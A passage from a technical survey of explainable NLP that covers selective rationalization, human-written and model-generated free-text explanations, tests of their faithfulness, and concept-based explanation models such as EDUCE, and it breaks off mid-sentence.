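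Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes in another way in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They trained a separate classifier to predict a selection model's decisions from the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without the words. For the 2016 model on IMDB film reviews, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They point out that this does not prove the encoder used the pattern, because the link could be innocent, for example if critics tend to place praise and complaints in different parts of a review. But the encoder receives the pattern along with the words, and nothing in its training prevents it from using both.

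### Stuck on the wrong sentence

The generator and encoder can also converge on real but inferior evidence. The encoder trains only on what the generator selects, so it learns to predict well from those selections but not from other text. Switching to better evidence then makes the prediction worse, so training steers the generator away from it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this interlocking.

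They illustrate it with a text of two sentences, of which the first is the better guide to the label. The generator selects one of them, and the encoder has adapted to one of them. The costs in their example are:

| | Encoder adapted to sentence 1 | Encoder adapted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Generator selects sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome has a loss of 1. But if both networks start with sentence 2, the loss is 2, and neither can reduce it alone, because it rises to 10 if only the generator switches and to 20 if only the encoder does.

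A generator that samples its selection can change its probabilities gradually, but that does not help. Let $p$ be the probability that it selects sentence 1. The expected loss is $p + 20(1-p)$ with the first encoder and $10p + 2(1-p)$ with the second. If the encoder always adapts to the generator, the loss is the lower of the two. It starts at 2 when $p = 0$, rises to 7.33 at $p = 2/3$, and falls to 1 at $p = 1$. A generator that starts below two-thirds and follows the gradient ends up always selecting the worse sentence. Yu and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in general, because the expected loss is linear in the selection probabilities for any fixed encoder, and the minimum of a set of linear functions is always concave.

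Attention suffers less from this problem because the network receives every sentence, each multiplied by a weight, and can learn that sentence 1 is useful even when its weight is small. The repair, called A2R, adds a second encoder that reads the whole text through attention weights. The generator's output provides these weights and also determines which words are selected. The generator learns from the attention-based encoder's loss plus a penalty for disagreement between the two encoders. After training, the model uses only the encoder that reads the selected words, so it still keeps unselected text out of its predictions.

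To provoke interlocking, Yu and colleagues first trained the encoder on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, and then trained the whole model to explain ratings of smell. After 20 rounds of this pretraining, the 2016 model selected the opening sentence in 80.5% of test reviews, and its F1 score against human marks was 11.0. A2R selected it in 41.5% and scored 46.3. When the models explained palate ratings instead, both failed, with F1 scores of 0.6. A version that used only attention to train the generator also failed on palate, so Yu and colleagues suspect a cause other than interlocking, possibly that the overtrained encoder's gradients had become too small to learn from.

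The models that scored 0.6 still predicted the palate label correctly in about 76% of reviews, using a sentence that was almost never about palate. Accuracy was also a poor guide to rationale quality without the artificial bad start. A2R raised F1 on palate from 51.0 to 58.0 and on smell from 65.9 to 70.0, but accuracy changed by less than one point.

*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) argues that A2R is not guaranteed to avoid interlocking and needs a tuned parameter to weight the attention branch. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) train the generator and the encoder separately rather than jointly. They look for a good generator by genetic search, which tries many candidates and recombines the better ones instead of following a gradient. They report better results than several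 recent competitors on one synthetic and one real dataset.

### Words that predict the label for the wrong reason

Interlocking is a failure to find the text that best predicts the label, but even that text may not be the reason for the label. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) discusses a beer review with a positive rating for smell. The sentence about smell predicts that rating, but so does the sentence about palate, because the two senses are related, and so does the overall verdict, because it sums up everything. Nothing in the 2016 objective favors the sentence about smell. Lei and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing training reviews with less correlated ratings.

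Chang and colleagues use the fact that spurious correlations tend to vary from one setting to another. Suppose that half of all remarks on smell are positive, and that they match the smell rating 90% of the time. The overall verdict also matches the rating 90% of the time. Now take a brand of beer for which 60% of the remarks on smell are positive. These remarks still match the rating 90% of the time, since the rating depends on the smell in the same way for every brand. But the share of positive ratings is now $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, and a positive verdict goes with a positive rating in

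$$\frac{0.58 \times 0.9}{0.58 \times 0.9 + 0.42 \times 0.1} \approx 92.6\%$$

of cases. A negative verdict goes with a negative rating in only 86.7%. Knowing the brand therefore helps someone who predicts the rating from the verdict, but not someone who predicts it from the remarks on smell.

Invariant rationalization builds this test into training. Two encoders read the same selected words, and one of them also learns which environment (here, which brand) the review comes from. In its simplest form, the generator's objective is

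$$\mathcal{L}_i + \lambda(\mathcal{L}_i - \mathcal{L}_e)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the loss of the encoder that knows the environment and $\mathcal{L}_i$ that of the encoder that does not. If the extra information improves the prediction, the generator pays for the gap and has to look for other words.

In one experiment, Chang and colleagues inserted a comma or a full stop into IMDB film reviews so that the mark usually agreed with the label. The two halves of the training data served as the two environments, and the mark agreed with the label more often in one than in the other. In the test data, the mark usually agreed with the wrong label. The 2016 model selected the mark in 78.2% of test reviews and had a test accuracy of 72.3%. The invariant model never selected it and had a test accuracy of 87.1%.

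A complement predictor would make this problem worse. It can use any inserted mark left outside the rationale to predict the label, so training pushes the generator to select them all. Chang and colleagues left it out of the film experiment for that reason but included it in a test on beer reviews, where they trained on the reviews with the most correlated ratings, the opposite of what Lei and colleagues did. With 20 words selected for appearance, the model with a complement predictor had the best accuracy on the validation data (82.6%, against 81.3% for the invariant model), but its F1 score against the human annotations was 14.5, compared with 53.5 for the invariant model. The invariant model's advantage was usually smaller, and for smell, with 10 words selected, the complement predictor was very slightly ahead.

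The method needs at least two environments in which the spurious correlation differs, and someone has to supply them. The invariant model gives better rationales because it is a better classifier, not because its rationales reflect its computation more accurately. When the 2016 model selected the inserted comma, the rationale already showed correctly what the encoder used.

### Correlations created by the selection

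All of this assumes that the spurious correlation is already in the data. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that selecting words can itself create one. Take 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, each of which contains a full stop and a comma, so neither mark is correlated with the label. Early in training, the generator happens to select the full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. The encoder receives only the selected text, where 60% of the full stops come from positive reviews. Once the encoder has learned this, the generator can lower its loss by selecting the full stop in more of the positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation. The label is independent of the full stop in the dataset, but not after conditioning on this generator having selected it.

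Liu and colleagues removed accuracy from the generator's training, so it selected about 10% of each beer review more or less at random. An encoder trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a classifier trained on the full texts. The full-text classifier was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so they apparently contained little sentiment. Some of this drop may have occurred because that classifier had been trained only on whole reviews.

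The 95% did not carry over to the validation reviews, which suggests that the encoder had overfitted to accidental patterns in the training selections. Nothing in this experiment rewarded the generator for predicting the label, so its selections could not have been a code for the label. The experiment therefore supports the first half of the argument, that an encoder will readily learn from meaningless selections. Support for the second half, that the generator then reinforces those selections, comes from the theory and from how well the remedy works.

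The remedy is another network, the attacker, which selects words from a review to make the encoder predict the wrong label. This is easy if a full stop makes the encoder predict positive, because negative reviews have full stops too, but harder if the encoder relies on real praise, which negative reviews contain little of. Training then pushes the encoder towards a 50:50 prediction on whatever the attacker selects, which weakens the code.

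Mixed reviews are a potential problem because the attacker could select real praise from a review that is negative overall. Liu and colleagues assume that a phrase of praise occurs at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, it occurs equally often in both, so the encoder's target for the phrase is 1 in half of the cases and 0.5 in the other half, an average of 0.75. The encoder still predicts "positive" for real praise, but with less confidence.

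With about 10% of the words selected, the attacker raised the 2016 model's F1 score on appearance from 48.8 to 57.8, the largest gain among nine combinations of beer aspect and rationale length. Scores improved in all nine, by as little as 0.9 points. Liu and colleagues also found that the attacker reversed the encoder's prediction in a large majority of reviews without the remedy, but in close to 50% with it, about the rate expected from guessing. They used a version of the beer data from which Lei and colleagues had already removed the correlations between ratings, so methods such as invariant rationalization would have had little to correct.

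### Training that depends on luck

Some bad rationales have a more mundane cause. The 2016 model learns from randomly drawn selections, and the resulting gradients are noisy. Bastings and colleagues replaced the draws of 0 or 1 with a distribution they call HardKuma, which can produce exact zeros and ones but also lets ordinary gradients through. It starts with a random number $k$ between 0 and 1, whose distribution depends on two parameters that the generator computes for each word. The number is then stretched and clipped:

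$$t = -0.1 + 1.2k, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, t))$$

If $k$ is 0.05, then $t$ is −0.04 and the mark $z$ is exactly 0. If $k$ is 0.95, then $t$ is 1.04 and the mark is exactly 1. If $k$ is 0.5, the mark is 0.5, and a small change in the generator's parameters changes it slightly, so the generator gets a usable gradient. With both of the distribution's parameters at 0.5, about 16% of marks are exactly 0 and 21% are exactly 1.

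HardKuma also has a formula for the probability of a zero, which gives the expected number of selected words without sampling. Bastings and colleagues use this to set a target, such as 13% of the text, and let training adjust the penalty until the model meets it. This removes much of the trial and error over rationale length. On the single sentences from film reviews, HardKuma classified 45.8% correctly, compared with 42.2% for the sampled model, with about the same share of words selected. One drawback is that a mark of 0.5 dims a word instead of hiding or showing it, so a reader can't assume that every selected word is fully visible to the encoder.

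Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, gave up joint training. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score each word's importance to it, for example by attention weights or gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken span, up to a fixed length.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever sees these extracts.

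The importance scores do not have to be faithful to the first classifier. They only determine what the second classifier reads, and the extracts explain the second classifier's predictions.

Jain and colleagues used the pretrained language model BERT in every method and ran each method with five random seeds. On short film-review sentences, the 2016 model's F1 score for predicting the label averaged 0.71 when it selected unbroken spans, but ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 depending on the seed. FRESH with attention scores averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.80 to 0.82. On long film reviews it reached 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the full text. The two methods did about equally well on news topics, where the 2016 model scored 0.92 and FRESH scored 0.91.

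HardKuma did badly in these tests, averaging 0.60 on the short sentences. Jain and colleagues suggest that blanking out words may disrupt networks like BERT, particularly when their lower layers stay fixed, as they did here. So the good results Bastings and colleagues had with recurrent networks may not carry over to such networks. The spread between seeds is also a reason for some caution about Liu and colleagues' gains on text, which all come from one seed. But improvements in all nine beer settings are unlikely to be pure luck.

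Separate training prevents the two classifiers from learning a shared code, because the second one's errors are not used to train the selector. Information about the label can still leak into the selection, since the first classifier processes the whole text and its prediction can affect which words score highly. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test on IMDB reviews, the positions of the selected words alone predicted FRESH's decisions 54.2% of the time, much closer to chance than the 2016 model's 69.1%. On news topics, they predicted FRESH's decisions 35.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

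### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Jain and colleagues call FRESH faithful by construction, and the description fits any model whose encoder receives only the selected words. In such a model, as in the 2016 model, no other words contribute to the encoder's prediction. This is true whether the selected text is a full stop that signals "positive" or a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

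The faithfulness guarantee doesn't cover why the generator selects particular words. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the generator has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It selects "disappointed", from which the encoder predicts "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive, because the generator would select something else. The rationale is plausible, and it is faithful in the sense of the guarantee, but it hides the influence of "Iran" on the prediction.

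They propose reversing the order. A classifier first makes its prediction from the full text. A selector then looks for words from which the same classifier makes the same prediction, and a final step verifies that it does. Accuracy cannot suffer, because the prediction comes from the full text, and the selected words are shown to support it. However, this method no longer guarantees that unselected words played no part in the prediction, since "Iran" was also in the classifier's input. The highlight is therefore presented as supporting evidence, not as everything the classifier used.

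*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, a 2019 paper by the team behind invariant rationalization, takes another approach and generates rationales for every possible class instead of only the correct one. Chang and colleagues describe this as a form of counterfactual reasoning. For the review of the film about Iran, a reader might see "interesting" as the rationale for a positive label and "disappointed" for a negative one. The two rationales would show that the review contains evidence for both labels, but not why one outweighed the other.

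The rationale doesn't show how the encoder uses the words, which Jain and colleagues list among the limitations of their method. The encoder can be as complex as any other neural network. If it predicts a good palate rating from "smooth, not quite creamy", the rationale is the same whether it took "not quite creamy" as a small complaint or ignored "not quite" and counted "creamy" as praise.

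## 2018 to 2022: training models to write their reasons

A rationale made of selected words doesn't show how those words are related. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical model that highlights "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors" when it compares two sentences. A reader can't tell whether the model has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or whether it connected "mountain" with "outdoors" at all. A written sentence can state these relations. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers trained models to write such sentences using large numbers of human-written explanations.

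### Explanations written by people

The e-SNLI dataset adds explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), in which about 570,000 pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, are labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" are labeled "contradiction", with the explanation "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed".

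Crowd workers first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation that used at least half of them. Camburu and colleagues collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair. They graded a sample of 1,000 and estimated an error rate of 9.6% overall. The rate was nearly 20% for entailment, where workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons.

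A network can often guess SNLI labels without understanding the sentences, because words like "nobody" and "sleeping" in a hypothesis usually go with a contradiction. A network that read only the hypotheses got 66 of 100 test labels right. A similar network that wrote explanations from the hypotheses alone got only about 7 of 100 right, so spurious correlations help much less in producing correct explanations than correct labels.

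*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Version 1.0 covers 7,610 training and 950 validation questions with three possible answers each, and version 1.11 covers 9,741 and 1,221 with five. In one example, the question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time".

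CoS-E is a noisy dataset. In one example quoted in *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), the question is what you fill with ink to print, the answer is "printer", and the human explanation is "health complications". Raters for the paper judged 100 human explanations from each dataset and accepted 78% of those from e-SNLI but only 16% of those from CoS-E. A model that imitated CoS-E perfectly would therefore write many bad explanations.

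Grading the models' explanations automatically was also hard. Camburu and colleagues tried BLEU, which measures how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference text. Their first model scored 22.4 against the human explanations, almost the same as one human explanation against two others (22.5), but only about a third of the model's explanations were correct. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), researchers using e-SNLI therefore usually checked 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

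### Explaining before or after the label

Some of these models write the explanation before the label and others write it after, and Sun still classifies systems this way in 2026. The order matters because an explanation can't have influenced the label if it was written afterward.

Camburu and colleagues' first model predicts a label and then explains it. It turns the two sentences into a numerical summary, from which a classifier chooses the label. Another network then writes an explanation from the same summary, with the chosen label as its first word. Accuracy was 84.0%, the same as without explanations. The model labeled 80 of the first 100 test pairs correctly, and 34.7% of its explanations for those pairs were correct. Because the label is chosen first, the explanation can't have influenced it. Training on explanations changed the shared summary and so may have affected the labels in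 general, but this doesn't make a particular explanation the reason for a particular label.

In their other design, one network first writes an explanation, and a separately trained network then predicts the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.7%, but the share of correct explanations rose to 64.3%. Explaining first doesn't account for the whole increase. The explaining network also used attention, without which the share was 49.8%, and Camburu and colleagues had tuned the predict-first model for label accuracy only.

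With this design, the explanation must influence the label, since the second network receives nothing else. But as with the selection models, the design doesn't guarantee anything about how the first network arrived at its text. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that a network has to infer the label before it can explain it. It can then pass the label on through the form of the sentence. Explanations in e-SNLI tend to follow patterns such as "X implies Y" for entailment and "Just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs, so the second network may need only the pattern. Camburu and colleagues found that a classifier could recover the label from a human explanation alone 96.8% of the time. The selection models could use similar codes, such as a full stop for "positive", but a code in the form of a fluent sentence is much harder to notice.

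Predicting from the explanation alone is also a poor fit for some tasks. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" supports the answer "have fun" only if the reader knows the question. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained classifiers on human explanations with and without the original input. On the five-choice version of CoS-E, accuracy was 80.8% with the question and 68.6% without it. On e-SNLI the difference was only one point, probably because its annotators were told to write explanations that make sense on their own.

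In Rajani and colleagues' system, CAGE, the language model GPT generates an explanation from the question and the possible answers, and a BERT classifier then takes the explanation as input along with the question and each answer. The explanations raised accuracy on the three-choice validation questions from 63.8% to 72.6%, but on the five-choice test questions accuracy was slightly lower with them than without (55.7% against 56.7%). The classifier could in principle answer without using the explanation, but explanations can influence its answers. When Rajani and colleagues replaced 50 explanations with misleading ones, accuracy dropped from 60% to 30%.

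"Explain Yourself!" tested CAGE's explanations by asking people to guess the answer from the explanation without seeing the question, not by asking whether the explanation was correct. People guessed the model's answer 42% of the time from CAGE's explanations, and the human answer 52% of the time from human explanations.

### Both in one output

Narang and colleagues simplified the design by using a single text-to-text network, T5. They added the word "explain" to the input and trained the model to write the label, then "explanation:", then the reason. Their largest version, with 11 billion parameters, reached 92.3% accuracy on e-SNLI, and raters accepted 90% of its explanations, compared with 78% of human ones. On CoS-E, raters accepted only 30% of the model's explanations, but this was almost twice the rate for human ones.

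T5 generates text from left to right and writes the label first, so the explanation cannot influence the label. The same network produces both and may well use the same evidence for each, but the training does not require it to. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

They also found that 100 human explanations were enough for the model to beat Camburu and colleagues' BLEU score on e-SNLI. A model that needs so few examples must already have learned most of how to write plausible explanations during pretraining. Fluency is therefore weak evidence that a model is describing its own decision.

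### One explanation for each possible label

Kumar and Talukdar wanted a system that would let them test whether the explanation affected the prediction. NILE has three copies of the language model GPT-2, trained separately on human explanations for entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs. Each copy writes an explanation supporting its own label. For the adult with the stick, the entailment copy might write that a person holding a stick is empty-handed. A network based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, then scores each explanation together with the sentence pair and picks the label with the highest-scoring explanation.

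Here the explanations come before the label, which depends on a comparison between them. But the scoring network also takes the sentence pair as input. If an explanation's wording shows that it argues for entailment, the network can score it by checking only whether the pair is a case of entailment, ignoring what the explanation says. To discourage this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which an explanation had the right form but belonged to another pair, and trained the network to score the real one higher.

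Kumar and Talukdar then tested both versions by replacing each explanation with one of the same type written for a different pair. Without the extra training, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so the scorer had made little use of the explanations' content. With the extra training, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to guessing. They admit that this larger drop is partly because the scorer had been trained to reject such mismatches, and they expect that it may have learned other shortcuts. Still, the drop is direct evidence that the label depended on whether the explanation fitted the pair. Neither of the predict-first designs could pass this test, because changing their explanations would not change the label.

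The table below shows SNLI results for the main designs. The last column is based on the first 100 test pairs, except for Narang and colleagues, who used 100 examples and counted all predictions. The other figures cover only correctly labeled pairs.

| System | Order | Label accuracy (%) | Explanations judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues | Predict, then explain | 84.0 | 34.7 |
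| Camburu and colleagues | Explain, then predict | 81.7 | 64.3 |
| The same design, rebuilt by Kumar and Talukdar | Explain, then predict | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| NILE | Explain every label, then choose | 90.7 | 90.6 |
| Narang and colleagues | Label and explanation in one output | 92.3 | 90.0 |

Different people judged the explanations in each study, so small differences between studies mean little. But when Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt Camburu and colleagues' system with pretrained networks, still generating the explanation before the label, the share of correct explanations rose from 64.3% to 92.5%. Pretraining seems to have improved the explanations much more than the choice of order did. By 2020, models could write explanations that people judged correct about 90% of the time, whether or not those explanations influenced the label.

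### Explanations that contradict each other

A model that gives its real reasons should not give opposite reasons for the same situation, unless its reasoning is inconsistent. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for such contradictions in the explain-then-predict model from 2018.

For each explanation the model wrote, they produced contradictory statements, for example by deleting "not" or by changing "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" to "Eat implies sleep". They trained a second network to reconstruct a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation, and used it to generate a hypothesis that might lead the original model to write the contradictory statement. They then gave the original model this new hypothesis and checked whether it wrote that statement.

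In one case, the premise was that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. Given the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside". Given "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside".

The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. About 82% of the new hypotheses in a sample were realistic, which suggests roughly 443 genuine cases, or 4.5% of the test set. The true number is probably higher, because the search counted only exact matches with the prepared statements. But Camburu and colleagues found no contradictions when they searched by hand, so a user might not run into one often.

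Two explanations can contradict each other and still both be faithful. The model may have treated snowboarding as an outdoor activity for one hypothesis and an indoor one for the other, in which case its reasoning is at fault. The test shows that there is a problem, but further work is needed to find out whether it lies in the reasoning or the explanations.

Better language models still contradicted themselves. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023) applied a faster version of the search to WT5 and CAGE and found contradictions in both. It also found that models with better explanations do not necessarily contradict themselves less.

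### Explanations that give away the answer

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps an observer predict the model's output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, point out that an explanation can pass this test trivially by restating the output. One CommonsenseQA question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. If the explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", the observer can choose "exhaustion" without learning anything about why the model chose it.

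Hase and colleagues call this label leakage, and estimate that it occurs in about 85% of human explanations in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. They don't consider it a fault in itself, since good explanations often mention their conclusion, but leakage makes it hard to tell whether the rest of the explanation is useful.

Their solution is to score leaking and non-leaking explanations separately. The observer is another T5 model, trained to predict the first model's outputs from the input, the explanation or both. For example $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the observer predicts the output correctly from the input and the explanation together, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $b_i$ be the same for the input alone. The explanation counts as leaking, with $k_i = 1$, if the observer predicts the output correctly from the explanation alone. Otherwise $k_i = 0$. Each group gets its own score, and the leakage-adjusted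 score (LAS) is the average of the two:

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, k_i = k} (a_i - b_i), \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1}{2}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of non-leaking and leaking explanations. The difference $a_i - b_i$ shows whether the explanation improved on the input alone.

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak. For these, the observer predicts 80 outputs correctly from the input alone and 88 with the explanation. For the other 10, it predicts 6 correctly from the input alone and 4 with the explanation. The explanations raise the total from 86 to 92, but $\text{LAS}_1$ is $8/90 \approx 0.089$ and $\text{LAS}_0$ is $-2/10 = -0.2$, so the final score, their average, is about $-0.056$, or $-5.6$ points. The score is negative because the explanations that don't give away the answer make the observer less accurate.

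Hase and colleagues rebuilt several designs with T5 and compared them with human explanations (scores in percentage points):

| Explanations | SNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| One network for both tasks, explanation written without the label | −15.8 | −7.1 |
| One network for both tasks, explanation written for the predicted label | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Explain, then predict (as in CAGE) | 0.6 | 3.8 |
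| One explanation per answer, then choose | 6.7 | 10.3 |

The last design, which resembles NILE, does about as well as people. The margins of error are wide, about 4.5 points either way for its SNLI score, so its lead over humans there isn't meaningful. The third row shows most clearly how large the leakage problem is. With those explanations, the observer predicted 99.97% of the model's SNLI outputs, but the adjusted score is only 4.3.

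Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the label, and the adjusted score had little relation to the ratings. In the studies above, people may therefore have approved of some explanations that merely repeated the label convincingly.

A high adjusted score does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. An explanation written to justify a label the model has already chosen can help the observer guess that label, even if the model chose it for some other reason.

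### Adding noise

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a connection between the label and the explanation inside the model. They used the one-output design with a smaller T5 and added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the label and the explanation depend on the same processing, they should fail at about the same noise level. If one fails while the other still works, the connection can't be strong.

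They measured the label's stability by how often the label changed, and the explanation's quality by how much it helped another classifier find the correct answer. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, both held up to a noise variance of 15 but had collapsed at 20. For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" at 15 and explained that this is what people are trying to do. At 20 it produced fragments of the question, along with the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger".

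Wiegreffe and colleagues say that a faithful model must pass this test, but that an unfaithful one could pass it too. The test may be easy to pass, because a model that can no longer produce a sentence has lost most of its information about the input. That loss would probably ruin both the label and the explanation, even if the model computed them in quite different ways.

Their other, more specific test used gradients to find the input words that mattered most for the label, then hid those words and retrained the model. This made the explanations worse than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation also reduced label accuracy more than hiding random words did. So the label and the explanation rely to some extent on the same words, though the model could still use "hamburger" one way to choose an answer and another way to justify it.

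### Selecting words, adding knowledge and writing the reason

Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, combined extractive and abstractive rationales in a system called RExC. One of their examples pairs a premise about men in a bicycle race with a hypothesis about people riding bikes. RExC handles it in five steps:

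1. Select words from the input, here "men", "people", "bicycle race" and "riding bikes".
2. Give each selected phrase to a model trained on commonsense facts, which produces many statements about it.
3. Select the relevant statements, such as "bicycle race requires bikes" and "men are people".
4. Write an explanation from these statements and the input.
5. Predict the label, here entailment, from the explanation and the input.

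Both selection steps use Bastings and colleagues' HardKuma distribution. The system learns from labels and human explanations, without annotations of which words or facts to select.

Majumder and colleagues asked people whether each explanation justified the answer, using 250 correct predictions per system and dataset. The table gives label accuracy and the percentage of explanations that received a plain "yes":

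| System | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI "yes" | CoS-E accuracy | CoS-E "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanations | – | 94.1 | – | 74.5 |
| NILE | 91.9 | 80.1 | – | – |
| CAGE | – | – | 72.1 | 35.4 |
| WT5 | 92.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 53.9 |
| RExC | 92.9 | 93.9 | 83.6 | 74.3 |
| RExC without selecting input words | 92.3 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 45.2 |
| RExC, selected facts only | 92.4 | 85.8 | 83.1 | 73.2 |

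RExC's explanations were about as acceptable as human ones. The 74.5% for human explanations in CoS-E is hard to reconcile with the 16% that Narang and colleagues reported. Such ratings depend a great deal on the raters, the wording of the question and perhaps the version of the dataset, so comparisons within one study are safer.

Most of the gain seems to come from finding facts about the right words. Without the first selection step, approval fell to about WT5's level on e-SNLI and below it on CoS-E. The version in the last row was never trained on human explanations and presents the selected facts as its explanation, yet people preferred it to WT5 on both datasets. When Majumder and colleagues replaced the fact-generating model with a search of ConceptNet, a database of commonsense facts, the search found nothing for 23% of the e-SNLI inputs and the explanations became worse.

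The selected words also matched human highlights better than the words selected by earlier extractive models did. Word-level F1 was 73.5 against 70.2 on e-SNLI, and 56.1 against 51.9 on CoS-E. Majumder and colleagues suggest that having to find useful facts and write an explanation makes the system select more informative words.

RExC passed both of Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests. It also did well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but Majumder and colleagues calculated these scores by retraining the model on the reduced texts. These scores therefore measure how much a newly trained model can learn from the selected words, which may differ from how much the original model relied on them. Because RExC's last step uses the whole input as well as the explanation, the model can also base its label on words that appear in neither its selection nor its explanation.

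## 2019 to 2025: explaining predictions through shared concepts

A model might label a news article Business and give "retail sales bounced back" as the rationale, but that rationale doesn't show how the model would treat "profits rose sharply" in another article. Starting in 2019, several researchers tried to link such phrases by having the model sort phrases from many texts into a small set of concepts. A concept is a meaning, such as "economy", that many text spans in different inputs share.

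Concept-based explanations can be local or global. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, calls them local if they list the concepts active in one input and global if they list the concepts that matter for a whole class.

### From excerpts to a list of yes and no

Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019), in *EDUCE*, begin with how a person might categorize a news article. The reader notices "the government said", which is about politics, and "retail sales bounced back", which is about the economy. An article about both probably belongs under Business. Their model, also called EDUCE, works in a similar way:

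1. For each concept, pick one excerpt of three to ten consecutive words.
2. Decide from the excerpt whether the concept is present. In the example, "retail sales bounced back" switches on one concept and "the government said" another, but "a midsummer slump" does not switch on a third.
3. Predict the label from the resulting list of yes and no values alone.

Bouchacourt and Denoyer set only the maximum number of concepts, which was ten in the main experiments. During training, the model learns what each of the ten numbered slots represents. People name the slots, for example "economy" or "politics", after looking at the excerpts.

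A recurrent network that reads the whole article picks the excerpts. The other two steps are much simpler. EDUCE represents an excerpt by $s$, the average of fixed vectors for its words, and computes the probability that concept $c$ is present as

$$p(z_c = 1 \mid s) = \sigma(\alpha_c \cdot s)$$

where $\alpha_c$ is a list of weights learned for that concept. Since $s$ is an average, $\alpha_c \cdot s$ is the average of a separate score for each word. The word "sales" therefore has the same score for a given concept in every article, and one could print a list of the words that count most for and against each concept. Word order within the excerpt makes no difference.

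In the last step, each concept present adds a fixed weight to each label's score. Suppose "economy" adds 3 to Business and nothing to World, while "politics" adds 0.5 to Business and 2 to World. An article with both concepts scores 3.5 for Business and 2 for World. If the other two labels, Sports and Sci/Tech, each score 0, the probability of Business is 78%. Without "economy", the scores would be 0.5 and 2, and the model would predict World with a probability of 67%.

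These weights apply to every article. With ten concepts and four labels, there are only 40 weights and 1,024 possible lists of yes-or-no answers. Two articles with the same list get the same prediction, whatever else they contain.

### Keeping the concepts apart

If the model were trained only for accuracy, a slot could pick up finance in one article and football in the next. Bouchacourt and Denoyer prevent this with a second classifier, trained along with the rest of the model, that predicts which slot an excerpt came from. The slot number serves as the training label, so nobody has to label any concepts.

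The training objective includes this concept classifier's loss, multiplied by a constant. If "the government said" activates two concepts, the classifier can't identify which one it came from, and the loss rises. To keep the loss low, the excerpts for one concept have to resemble each other across articles and differ from those for other concepts. The 2016 objective had no comparable term linking the selections from different texts.

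To measure consistency, Bouchacourt and Denoyer collected the excerpts that switched on concepts in the test data, trained a fresh classifier on some of them and tested it on the rest. They used two datasets, AG News with four categories and DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, with 14:

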